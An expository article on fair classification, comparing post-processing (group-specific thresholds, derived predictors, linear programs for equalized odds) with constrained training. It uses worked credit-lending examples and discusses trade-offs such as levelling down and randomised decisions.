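# Fair classification by post-processing or by constrained training: methods, guarantees and trade-offs

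## The choice between adjusting a trained classifier and retraining it

Fair classification in machine learning deals with decision rules whose mistakes fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. The standard example is a lender with a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The model does well on average, but among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses those from one group more often than those from another. The lender can keep the model and change how it turns the model's outputs into decisions, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group. This is post-processing. Or it can retrain the model with a limit on this difference between the groups as part of the training, which is constrained training (much of the literature calls it in-processing). A third option is pre-processing, which *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in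 Machine Learning* (2026) defines as modifying the training data before fitting the model, for example by giving some records more weight.

The problem appears in real credit records. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, used a national sample of credit-bureau files to simulate a lender that approves everyone above a single, profit-maximising cut-off. Among people who would repay, the lender approved 91% of those living outside low- and moderate-income areas and 85% of those living inside them. The model did not use location as an input, but its scores predicted repayment less well in poorer areas. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described a similar result from a preprint study, in which credit-scoring tools were 5 to 10 percent less accurate for lower-income and minority borrowers. Removing group membership from the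 data therefore does not solve the problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who formalised post-processing for error rates in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that the remaining features often predict the group.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier is a rule that guesses an unknown yes-or-no fact about a person from known ones. The known facts, such as payment history or the number of open accounts, are the features, X. The unknown fact is the outcome, Y, which equals 1 for a loan applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The group attribute, A, is the protected characteristic, such as race or sex, across which errors or decisions are compared. Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as the estimated probability of repayment. The lender then approves everyone whose score is above a threshold.

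The counts below are invented. They describe 200 applicants, 100 in each group, and a score that takes only a few values.

| Group | Score | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 35 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 |

(A real lender never finds out what the people it refused would have done. Meursault and colleagues got round this by assuming that people would treat the hypothetical loan as they treated their actual debts.)

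With a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the lender approves 50 people in each. Of the 50 people in each group who would repay, it approves 45 in group 0 and 35 in group 1, so the true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.7. Of the 50 in each group who would default, it approves 5 in group 0 and 15 in group 1, so the false positive rates are 0.1 and 0.3. A creditworthy applicant therefore has a 30% risk of refusal in group 1, compared with 10% in group 0.

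The score is calibrated as a probability. Of the people in group 1 with a score of 0.7, seven in ten repay, and of those with a score of 0.4, four in ten do. But the score separates good risks from bad ones less sharply in group 1, which puts creditworthy people in that group at a disadvantage.

### Three criteria and the gap between groups

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions in all groups. The single threshold meets it exactly, since the lender approves half of each group, but it denies loans to the 15 people in group 1 who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also point out that even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when groups repay at different rates.

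Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), to be the same for every group a, where Ŷ is the decision and Ŷ = 1 means approval. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), to be the same for every group. The single threshold fails both criteria.

If the lender now lowers the threshold to 0.3 for group 1 only, it approves 25 more people there, of whom 10 would repay and 15 would default. The true positive rate in group 1 rises to 45 of 50, the same as in group 0, so the rule meets equal opportunity. But it no longer meets demographic parity, because the lender now approves 75% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. It also moves further from equalized odds, with false positive rates of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0.

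The fairness gap measures such failures as the largest difference between groups in the rate that the chosen criterion equalises. Equalized odds equalises two rates, so its gap is the larger of the two differences. The single threshold has a gap of 0 for demographic parity and 0.2 for both equal opportunity and equalized odds. After the change, the gaps are 0.25 for demographic parity, 0 for equal opportunity and 0.5 for equalized odds.

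The tolerance is the largest gap between groups that one accepts. A tolerance of zero is rarely workable on a finite sample. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small example. If a sample holds two people from one group who would repay and three from the other, the true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The two rates match only if the lender approves all five people or none.

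In a case study by Hardt and colleagues, the lender's profit depended on the fairness criterion. They took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided the people into four racial groups, and calculated the most profitable thresholds under each requirement. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not default found it much harder to qualify than White or Asian ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under demographic parity, creditworthy Black applicants found it easier to qualify than others.

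### Whether error rates should be equal at all

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers should have equal error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that when the distribution of true risk differs between groups, error rates will differ even if every individual risk estimate is correct, and that it is often better to treat equally risky people alike. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) examine how equalizing error rates would affect diabetes screening. Patients typically benefit from a test if their risk exceeds 1.5%. Screening everyone above that threshold misses 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. To bring both figures to 0.7%, a clinic would have to screen White patients from a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only from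 2.5%. Some White patients would then be screened although they were unlikely to benefit, and some Asian patients who would probably benefit would not be screened.

Philosophers divide along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden holds that only one statistical condition is necessary for fairness: among people with a given score, the outcome must occur at the rate the score indicates, in every group. The lender's score in the table meets this condition. The same entry also gives an opposing argument, that disadvantaged people who would repay have trouble proving it because they share a poor neighbourhood and other markers of risk with people who would not. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) takes a middle position, that a different ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group is a reason to suspect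 unfairness but is not itself unfair. A lender usually cannot satisfy both sides, because when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect score cannot indicate the same chance of repayment in each group and also produce equal error rates.

Post-processing and constrained training both require a fairness criterion and a tolerance for violating it, and neither gives a reason for choosing them. The two methods can therefore be compared only for a criterion that someone has already chosen and is prepared to defend.

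### How much accuracy there is to lose

A fairness requirement cannot raise accuracy above that of the best rule available without it, and how much it lowers accuracy depends on how good the available rules are. The ideal starting point is the Bayes-optimal score, the true probability of the positive outcome given all the features available to the model. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare this score to a lookup table that holds the frequency of positive outcomes for every combination of features. No lender can fill in such a table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features and most combinations never occur in the data.

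Training instead searches a hypothesis class, the set of models the procedure can choose from. Meursault and colleagues tried two classes: logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted features, and a large collection of decision trees, which can also capture interactions between features. The trees predicted default better overall, but both kinds of model did worse for people in poorer areas.

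A trained model must be tested on held-out data, which is labelled data from the same population that was not used to fit the model. A model fits the people it was trained on better than it will fit new applicants, and its fairness gap can also be larger for new applicants than it was in training. Meursault and colleagues trained each model on eight quarters of records and tested it on eight later quarters, which is a stricter test because the population may have changed in between.

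The trade-off curve (also called the Pareto frontier) gives the best accuracy reachable at each fairness gap. The applicants in the table provide an example. Under the single threshold, the lender decides correctly for 160 of the 200 people (80%), with an equal-opportunity gap of 0.2. Lowering the threshold for group 1 closes the gap but reduces the number of correct decisions to 155 (77.5%). If the lender instead approves a randomly chosen half of the people with a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.1 and the expected accuracy is 78.75%. No rule that uses only this score and the group attribute does better at any of these gaps. Requiring an equalized-odds gap of zero lowers accuracy much more, to at most 70% for such a rule, because the lender has to decide as badly about group 0 as it does about group 1.

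Real curves can be flatter. In the simulation by Meursault and colleagues, closing the gap in true positive rates reduced the tree-based model's profit by about 0.6%, with one default cancelling the gain from four repaid loans. Equal opportunity reduced profit by far more, about 7%, in the study by Hardt and colleagues, but the two studies used different groups, scores and measures of profit, so neither figure is much of a guide to what another lender would lose.

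All of these curves are computed from an existing score. Retraining can produce a different score with a different curve. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which adjusting the existing model does no better than guessing, even though an accurate and fair rule could have been learned. Before choosing between the two approaches, a lender would especially want to know how often this happens in practice.

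### What separates the two remedies in practice

The most immediate difference between the two approaches is the access they require. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives the usual form of constrained training, which is to find the model h that minimises the loss L(h; D) on the training data D, subject to Δ(h) ≤ τ, where Δ is the fairness gap and τ the tolerance. A common variant replaces the hard limit with a penalty and minimises L(h; D) + λΩ(h), where Ω measures unfairness and λ is the penalty's weight. Both forms require changing the training procedure and running it on the original data. A lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau cannot do this. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper on an open toolkit of fairness methods, states that only post-processing can be used when the model is a black box and the training data are unavailable.

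Adjusting a trained classifier takes less computation than retraining it under a constraint. When the old model outputs only yes or no and there are two groups, the correction that Hardt and colleagues propose is an optimisation problem with four unknowns, which a laptop solves immediately. Constrained training means training the model again, and a lender that wants to see the whole trade-off curve has to do this for each tolerance or each value of λ. The extra computation hardly matters for a logistic regression, but it may be the deciding factor when the model is large.

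Separate thresholds are attribute-aware, meaning the lender must know an applicant's group at the moment of decision. Constrained training can use the group attribute during training and still produce an attribute-blind rule, which does not use it when deciding. Some lenders do not have this information, and others may not be free to act on it. Meursault and colleagues call it unclear whether American federal law would permit group-specific thresholds.

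Both methods also need data from every group, with each person's group and outcome known. Post-processing also needs each person's score but not their features, while constrained training needs the features. Small groups are a problem for both methods. Group 1 in the table contains only 50 people who would repay, so chance alone typically moves its measured true positive rate by six or seven percentage points. Dividing people by race, sex and age at once makes the problem worse. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often flag violations in such small groups that are essentially noise, while missing real disparities in larger ones.

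## Adjusting a trained classifier with group-specific thresholds

Hardt and colleagues start from a trained model and a held-out sample that records each person's group, outcome and model output. From this sample they compute a new decision rule, which they call a derived predictor, that uses only the model's output and the group attribute. The rule may be randomized, in which case two people from the same group with the same output can receive different decisions.

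The calculation treats the error rates in the sample as the true ones, which is reasonable only if the sample contains many people for every combination of group and outcome.

### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the model outputs only yes or no and there are two groups. A derived predictor then consists of four numbers. For each group a, the lender chooses a probability p of approving someone the model accepted, and a probability q of approving someone the model refused. If the model's rates in the group are FPR (false positive rate) and TPR (true positive rate), the new rates are

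new FPR = p · FPR + q · (1 − FPR)

new TPR = p · TPR + q · (1 − TPR)

With p = 1 and q = 0, the lender keeps the model's decisions. With p = q = 0 it refuses everyone, with p = q = 1 it approves everyone, and with p = 0 and q = 1 it reverses every decision. If the false positive rate is plotted on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, these four settings are the corners of a parallelogram for each group, and the other settings fill it in. The lender can move a group only to points in that group's parallelogram. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender can choose only from the points that lie in both parallelograms.

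The new rates and the expected loss from errors are all linear in the four numbers. Finding the shared point with the lowest expected loss is therefore a linear programming problem, which standard software solves exactly.

In this example, two groups are the same size, and half the people in each group are positive. The model has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.60 in group 0, and rates of 0.20 and 0.90 in group 1. It is wrong about 25% of people in group 0 and 15% in group 1. False positives and false negatives are equally bad.

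The solution is the point where the upper edges of the two parallelograms cross. Group 1's edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.20, 0.90), so TPR = 4.5 × FPR. Group 0's edge runs from (0.10, 0.60) to (1, 1), so TPR = 0.556 + 0.444 × FPR. They cross at a false positive rate of 0.137 and a true positive rate of 0.616. Each extra false positive brings more than one extra true positive to the left of this point and less than half of one to the right, so no other point in both parallelograms has a lower error rate.

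To bring group 1 to this point, the lender keeps each of the model's acceptances with probability 0.685 and refuses the rest. In group 0, it keeps all the acceptances and also approves a random 4.1% of the refusals. The fairness gap is now zero, but the error rate is 26% in both groups, which is higher than the original model's error rate for either group.

### Using the score

A yes-or-no output discards most of the information in a score. With the score itself, the lender can plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. For every threshold, the lender computes the false positive rate and the true positive rate of approving everyone above it, and marks the point on the same graph as before. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that no one is approved, and ends at (1, 1), where everyone is. The better the score separates the two outcomes, the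 closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

The procedure for equalized odds is then:

1. Draw the ROC curve of each group from held-out data.
2. Take the region between each curve and the diagonal. Where a curve dips inward, bridge the dip with a straight line. By randomising between thresholds, the lender can reach any point in this region.
3. Intersect the regions. The upper edge of the intersection follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate.
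4. On this edge, find the point with the lowest expected cost, which is the false positive rate times the share of negatives times the cost of a false positive, plus the corresponding product for people wrongly refused.
5. For each group, find a rule that reaches the point. If the point is on the group's curve, a single threshold does this. If it is below the curve, use two thresholds: approve everyone above the upper one, refuse everyone below the lower one, and approve people in between with a fixed probability.

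In the introductory example, the lender's score worked better in group 0. A threshold of 0.5 put group 0 at (0.1, 0.9) and group 1 at (0.3, 0.7). Group 1's curve is lower throughout, and group 1 is already at its lowest-loss point. The lender therefore keeps group 1's decisions and adjusts only group 0's, approving 75% of people with a score of 0.9 and 25% of people with a score of 0.1. It has to randomise at both scores because there are so few distinct ones. Errors in group 0 rise from 10% to 30%, so no equalized-odds rule based on that score can exceed 70% accuracy.

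A classifier can rarely satisfy equalized odds without randomisation. As Tang and Zhang (2022) show in *Attainability and Optimality*, a deterministic rule meets the criterion only if the people it approves make up exactly the same share of the positives in every group, and the same share of the negatives. There is no reason to expect real data to satisfy both conditions at once. Randomisation can turn any classifier that is at all informative into an informative rule that meets equalized odds. But the adjusted rule performs no better than the original did in its weakest group, and often performs worse.

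### Why equal opportunity needs no randomness

Equal opportunity constrains only the true positive rate. As the lender lowers a group's threshold, this rate rises from 0 to 1. If no large block of people shares the same score, it rises without jumps, so each group has a threshold that meets any target exactly. Hardt and colleagues show that the lender's cost is a convex function of the target, so the lender can find the best target by repeatedly comparing the cost at two targets and discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one.

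The same reasoning extends to a tolerance above zero. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives the form of the most accurate rule under equal opportunity or demographic parity when the Bayes-optimal score varies continuously. It has one threshold per group, and a single number t controls all the thresholds. For equal opportunity with two groups, one can derive them by adding t times the difference in true positive rates to the accuracy, and then checking for each person whether approval increases the total. With m₀ and m₁ for the shares of the whole population that are positive and belong to group 0 and group 1, approval increases the total when

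score > 1 / (2 − t/m₀) in group 0

score > 1 / (2 + t/m₁) in group 1

At t = 0 both thresholds are 1/2, which gives the most accurate rule without any constraint. As t grows, the threshold falls in group 1 and rises in group 0. The lender increases t until the gap is within the tolerance.

Scores with few distinct values are an exception, because the true positive rate then jumps as the threshold changes. The lender may have to approve a random fraction of the people who share a score. Randomising can also improve accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example in which a randomised rule satisfies demographic parity with an error of 3/8, lower than that of any deterministic rule that satisfies it.

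### When a derived predictor is the best possible fair rule

Although a derived predictor ignores the features, Hardt and colleagues prove that no rule using them can do better than the best derived predictor if the score is Bayes-optimal, that is, the true probability given both the features and the group.

The proof converts any fair rule f(X, A) into a derived predictor that performs identically. For a person from group a with score r, the new predictor ignores the person's own features, draws features X′ at random from those of people in group a with score r, and decides according to f(X′, a). It therefore depends only on the score and the group. Because the score is the true probability of a positive outcome, the features carry no further information about the outcome among people with the same group and score. Replacing a person's features with X′ therefore leaves the joint distribution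 of decision, group and outcome unchanged. Error rates, approval rates and expected cost depend only on this distribution, so they are unchanged too. This holds for every fair rule, so some derived predictor performs as well as the best one.

The argument applies to any loss function and any fairness criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and outcomes, such as equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity.

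No real score is Bayes-optimal, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an imperfect one. Let R* be the Bayes-optimal score and R the score the lender has. For a given group, outcome and threshold, compare the shares of people whom each score places above the threshold. The largest difference over all groups, outcomes and thresholds is the distance d(R, R*). For a loss between 0 and 1, the best equalized-odds rule derived from R satisfies

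expected loss ≤ expected loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 · d(R, R*)

and the same holds for equal opportunity. If the two scores' error rates never differ by more than two percentage points, the lender loses at most 5.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with the ideal fair rule. The reason is geometric. If the ROC curves of the two scores are close in every group, the regions under them are close, and so the lender can reach a shared point near the ideal one.

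The bound requires only that the scores have similar ROC curves, so they can disagree about individuals. But a lender cannot calculate the bound, because R* is unknown. Even a rule close to the best fair rule can be poor if the features are only weakly predictive. The result also gives no assurance about a score that is far from Bayes-optimal, for instance because the hypothesis class was too simple. In that case, retraining can do much better.

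### The credit-score study

The study of 2003 credit scores described in the introduction uses real data to show what the procedure costs a lender. Hardt and colleagues had only the distribution of scores in each racial group and the default rate at each score, not individual credit histories, but the procedure needs nothing more. A person counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so approving a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

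The maximum profit in the study is what a lender earns by setting the most profitable threshold for each group separately. The lender kept 80.2% of this profit under equalized odds and 92.8% under equal opportunity, and the difference comes from the intersection step. The scores predicted default best for White people, and the lender can use this extra accuracy under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, it has to classify everyone as poorly as the group for which the scores work worst. As a result, it also lends more cautiously, and creditworthy people in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

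These percentages are more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of its cost to a real lender. Hardt and colleagues chose to measure default on any account because it brings out the difference between the criteria. Such defaults are far more common than defaults on a particular new loan (18% against about 2% at the usual cut-off for prime loans).

### Equality by making people worse off

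In the worked example, equalized odds made the decisions less accurate in both groups. Out of 1,000 creditworthy people in each group, the number who got loans rose only from 600 to 616 in group 0 and fell from 900 to 616 in group 1. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by harming the better-off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is the normal result of enforcing group fairness while maximising accuracy.

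They illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. The hospital can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, flagging more patients reduces accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by moving some White patients from high risk to low risk. More cancers then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

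An accuracy-maximising procedure does this because changing the decisions about which the model is least certain adds the least error, and every group contains such people. The formulas for equal opportunity have the same effect, since they lower one threshold and raise the other. The effect is even clearer in the yes-or-no example. If the lender requires only equal opportunity, the most accurate solution leaves group 0 unchanged and cancels a third of the acceptances in group 1, so that both true positive rates are 0.60 and the average error is 25.8%. The lender could instead raise group 0's true positive rate to 0.90 by approving three quarters of the people in that group whom the model refused, but the average error would then be 29.4%. A program that only minimises error under this requirement will always return the first solution, even though no one in group 0 benefits from it.

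Constrained training does not avoid the problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues also tried it, using the Fairlearn toolkit on census income data, and found that it closed the gaps partly by lowering rates in the better-off group. They add that common reporting practice hides this. The fairness gap alone does not show whether one group's rate rose or the other's fell, so anyone judging an adjusted classifier should ask for each group's rates before and after the adjustment.

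Levelling down may sometimes be defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow it when a good is scarce and one group holds an entrenched advantage, as with funding for men's college sports. They also suggest that developers might use it temporarily, to make a biased system commercially unattractive until someone improves it. Neither reason applies well to cancer screening, where one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing away from another's. Credit is less clear, because a lender with a fixed budget must choose between applicants.

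Their alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Suppose the lender in the worked example requires a true positive rate of at least 0.70. It approves a quarter of the people the model refused in group 0, so that 700 of every 1,000 creditworthy people there get loans, and changes nothing in group 1. The average error is 23.1%, lower than under equalized odds. But a gap of 0.2 remains between the true positive rates, and the false positive rate in group 0 rises from 0.10 to 0.325, which means many more people there receive loans they will default on. The choice of 0.70 also has to be justified.

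Hardt and colleagues defend requiring equal rates because of how it changes the lender's incentives. Without a constraint, a lender may have little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, since its mistakes mainly harm the people in that group. Under equalized odds, the lender's profit depends on the group it predicts worst, so it has a strong reason to collect better data on that group. This is a plausible argument for regulation, but the benefit comes only once the lender invests in better data.

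A different argument concerns applicants' incentives. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who decide whether to qualify, for example by complying with a rule, knowing that the classifier makes errors. Qualifying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so the benefit of qualifying is the difference between these rates multiplied by the value of the decision. Equal error rates therefore give people in both groups the same incentive to qualify, provided the decision is worth the same to them. In the worked example, the adjustment lowers the difference from 0.50 in group 0 and 0.70 in group 1 to 0.48 in both, so the incentives become equal but weaker for both groups.

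### Allowing a tolerance

Much of the cost comes from insisting on a gap of exactly zero. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a version of the linear program that accepts a tolerance r, and supply it as a free software package called error-parity. (They needed it to compare post-processing fairly with other methods, which seldom reach a gap of zero.)

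In the strict version of the program, all groups must share one point. In the relaxed version, each group a has its own point (FPR_a, TPR_a), which must lie in the region under that group's ROC curve. The false positive rates of any two groups may differ by at most r, as may their true positive rates. The program minimises the total loss from errors, weighting each group's false positive rate by its share of the negatives and its true positive rate by its share of the positives. On a finite sample the regions are polygons, so the program is still linear.

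The table gives the solutions for the yes-or-no example.

| Tolerance | Group 0: FPR, TPR | Group 1: FPR, TPR | Acceptances kept in group 1 | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137, 0.616 | 0.137, 0.616 | 68.5% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.100, 0.600 | 0.144, 0.650 | 72.2% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.100, 0.600 | 0.156, 0.700 | 77.8% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.100, 0.600 | 0.200, 0.900 | 100% | 25.0% | 15.0% |

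At a tolerance of 0.05, group 0 is no worse off than under the original model, and group 1 recovers a little of what it lost. This partly answers the complaint that equalized odds harms everyone, but in one respect it strengthens the complaint about levelling down. The strict solution approved a few more creditworthy people in group 0, while the relaxed one leaves that group exactly where it was and narrows the gap only by making group 1 worse off.

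The result also depends on the relative sizes of the groups, which did not matter in the strict version. If group 1 were more than about 1.6 times as large as group 0, the most accurate solution at this tolerance would again approve some people in group 0 whom the model refused. These approvals raise group 0's true positive rate, so the lender can keep more acceptances in group 1.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the approach to several criteria at once, each with its own tolerance. One is predictive parity, which requires the share of positives among approved people to be the same in each group. This share is a ratio of two rates, so the constraint is not linear. They make it linear by requiring every group's share to lie within half the tolerance of a fixed central value, and repeat the calculation over a grid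 of central values. Where several randomised rules reach the same rates, they choose the one expected to change the fewest of the original decisions. On data about criminal defendants and on census income data, their rules approximately met demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, while changing few decisions and losing little more accuracy than necessary. They warn that estimates from small samples can be so noisy that no rule satisfies all the constraints.

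### Deciding by lottery

Many people would object to a lender that refuses a loan because of a random draw. One objection is that the lender deliberately ignores information it has about the applicant. Another is that the draw is unfair to people within the same group. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) points out that the people who lose out are chosen at random, so they are not necessarily those about whom the model was least certain.

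Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, illustrate this with the 2003 credit scores, rescaled from the usual 300 to 850. In their two-threshold solution, White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite having nearly the same risk of default as the one with 25. Black applicants who score between the two thresholds for their group have a 97.2% chance, which the rule doesn't give to White applicants at any score.

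The same authors replace the flat probability between the thresholds with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, then search for thresholds at which the new rule meets equalized odds. Depending on the type of curve, the applicant with a score of 49.5 is between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. Accuracy for White applicants was 82.42% with the flat probability and between 82.43% and 82.44% with the curves, and the fairness gap stayed below 0.0002. This is expected because, when a group's target point lies below its ROC curve, many different rules reach that point, and they all have the same error rates and therefore the same accuracy. A lender that has to randomise therefore has no good reason to use a flat probability, although the curve still leaves some decisions to chance.

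A tolerance can sometimes remove the need for randomisation. In an example from Cruz and Hardt that uses scores, strict equalized odds requires randomisation, but at a tolerance of 0.05 every group's best point is on its own ROC curve, so ordinary thresholds are enough. Even with a tolerance, the lender in the yes-or-no example still has to cancel 27.8% of group 1's acceptances at random, because the model gives no other way to choose among them. This is a practical reason to ask a vendor for scores as well as decisions.

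Tang and Zhang also warn that people may misuse a randomised rule in ways that make the final decisions deterministic, in which case the guarantee of equal error rates no longer holds. This could happen if loan officers repeated the draw until they got the answer they wanted. To prevent this, a lender would need to make one draw per applicant and record it.

The most attractive way to avoid the lottery is to improve the predictions for the group that has worse ones. Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information about people who are harder to classify. In one version, the decision-maker sets a different number of features for each group. In another, it collects features about each person until the predicted probability is high or low enough to decide. On Mexican household data and American income data, the first version gave both groups fewer errors of both kinds than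 a randomised method that used the same average amount of information per person. This approach requires further features that are informative for the group in question, and a lender that buys a finished score cannot add features to it. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

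## When adjusting after training loses accuracy

A derived predictor is as accurate as any fair rule can be if it starts from the true probability of the positive outcome. Lenders usually start from something worse, such as a yes-or-no decision or the score of a simple model. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases of both kinds in which adjustment does no better than guessing.

### A classifier that copies the group

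In the first example, the outcome Y is a fair coin flip, and the lender sees one feature X and the group attribute A, each either 0 or 1. X matches the outcome with probability 1 − 2ε and A matches it with probability 1 − ε, independently of each other once the outcome is given. With ε = 0.1, X is right for 80% of people and A for 90%. In lending terms, 90% of group 1 would repay and only 10% of group 0, an extreme difference. Out of 1,000 applicants, the expected numbers are:

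| Group A | Feature X | Would repay | Would default | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.308 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.027 |

The most accurate rule approves a row if more than half of the people in it would repay. This rule approves all of group 1 and refuses all of group 0, whatever the value of X, so its prediction always equals A. It is wrong about 100 people in 1,000, and its equalized-odds gap is 1, the largest possible.

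Now suppose the lender keeps only these decisions and corrects them. Everyone within a group has the same output, so the lender can only choose one approval probability for each group. Equalized odds requires the two probabilities to be equal, so every applicant has the same chance of a loan. Because half of the applicants would repay, the error is 0.5 whatever that chance is. Equal opportunity and demographic parity lead to the same result. Allowing a gap of 0.1 between the groups only lowers the minimum error to 0.46.

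A rule that copies X instead approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. It meets equalized odds exactly, with an error of 0.2. In this example, requiring equalized odds lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, and correcting the decisions after training lowers it by another thirty.

Correcting a very accurate model can still lose a lot of accuracy. The example works for any ε between 0 and 1/4, and as ε shrinks, the original model and the fair rule both approach perfect accuracy while the corrected rule stays at 0.5. The loss is limited when the original model's fairness gap is small. Woodworth and colleagues prove that closing a gap of α completely raises the error by at most α, because the lender can always give both groups the higher of their two false positive rates and the lower of their two true positive rates. A lender whose model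 has a gap of 0.05 therefore loses at most five percentage points of accuracy, even if it has kept only the model's decisions.

### Recovering the feature from the score

The last column of the table is the Bayes-optimal score. A lender that kept this score can set a threshold of about 0.83 for group 1 and 0.17 for group 0. It then approves the first and third rows, which are exactly the people with X = 1. The error is 0.2, and the rule needs no lottery. By the optimality theorem of Hardt and colleagues, no other equalized-odds rule does better.

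So the score contained all the information the lender needed, but cutting it at 0.5 lost that information by turning 0.973 and 0.692 into the same "yes", and 0.308 and 0.027 into the same "no". The bound on the extra loss from an imperfect score is too loose to be useful here. However the two labels are coded as numbers, their distance from the Bayes-optimal score is at least 0.8, so the bound allows an extra loss of more than 2, although no loss can exceed 1.

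The recovery also works when the score is continuous rather than limited to four values. Hardt and colleagues describe a population with a continuous feature, such as a driving record, that is related to the group A only through the outcome. If A is coded as −1 or 1, the best prediction depends on the sum of the feature and A. A lender that wants to approve everyone whose feature exceeds t can set the threshold on this sum at t + 1 in the group where A = 1 and t − 1 in the other.

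In both cases, though, the lender has to know each applicant's group to cancel the group's influence on the score. The lender would not need to know the group if the model were trained to use X alone.

### When the score itself leaves out the feature

The second example uses the same population, but the lender now has a score from a linear model, w₁X + w₂A + b, trained to minimise squared loss (the average squared difference between score and outcome). The hypothesis class is restricted in one of two ways. A sparse model can use only one of the two inputs. A norm-limited model can use both, but the absolute values of its weights can total at most 1/2 − 2ε, which is 0.3 here. Such limits are a standard protection against overfitting.

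In both versions the best model gives all its weight to A, the slightly better predictor, and none to X.

| Restriction | Most accurate score | Fair score using X | Squared loss of the fair score | Squared loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.8A + 0.1 | 0.6X + 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Norm-limited | 0.3A + 0.35 | 0.3X + 0.35 | 0.1825 | 0.25 |

Everyone in a group has the same score, so thresholds cannot separate them. The correction has to return a constant, and the best constant is 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25. For the fair score, Woodworth and colleagues state upper limits on the loss of 2ε − 4ε² in the sparse case and 1/16 + 3ε/2 + 3ε² in the norm-limited case. At ε = 0.1, these limits are 0.16 and 0.2425. The last plus sign in the second formula should be a minus, and the fair score they describe has a loss of 0.1825. The argument holds with either figure because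 both are below 0.25.

The failure is sensitive to how tight the restriction is. If the limit on the weights were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the best model would give X a weight of about 0.06. That would already be enough, because applicants with X = 1 would score slightly higher than others in their group, and group-specific thresholds could pick them out. Thresholds need only the right order within each group, and the size of the differences does not matter. (On a small sample, of course, a training procedure might miss so small a weight.)

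A restricted class does not always cause a loss. Woodworth and colleagues consider a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which allows a score to vary with the group only as much as its covariance with the outcome implies. For linear models under squared loss, with no limit on the number or size of the weights, they prove that the best score meeting this criterion can be computed from only the best unconstrained score and the group attribute. The lender rescales the score and shifts it by a fixed amount in each group. The loss in the second example comes from limiting the weights, since a linear model without that limit would have kept X.

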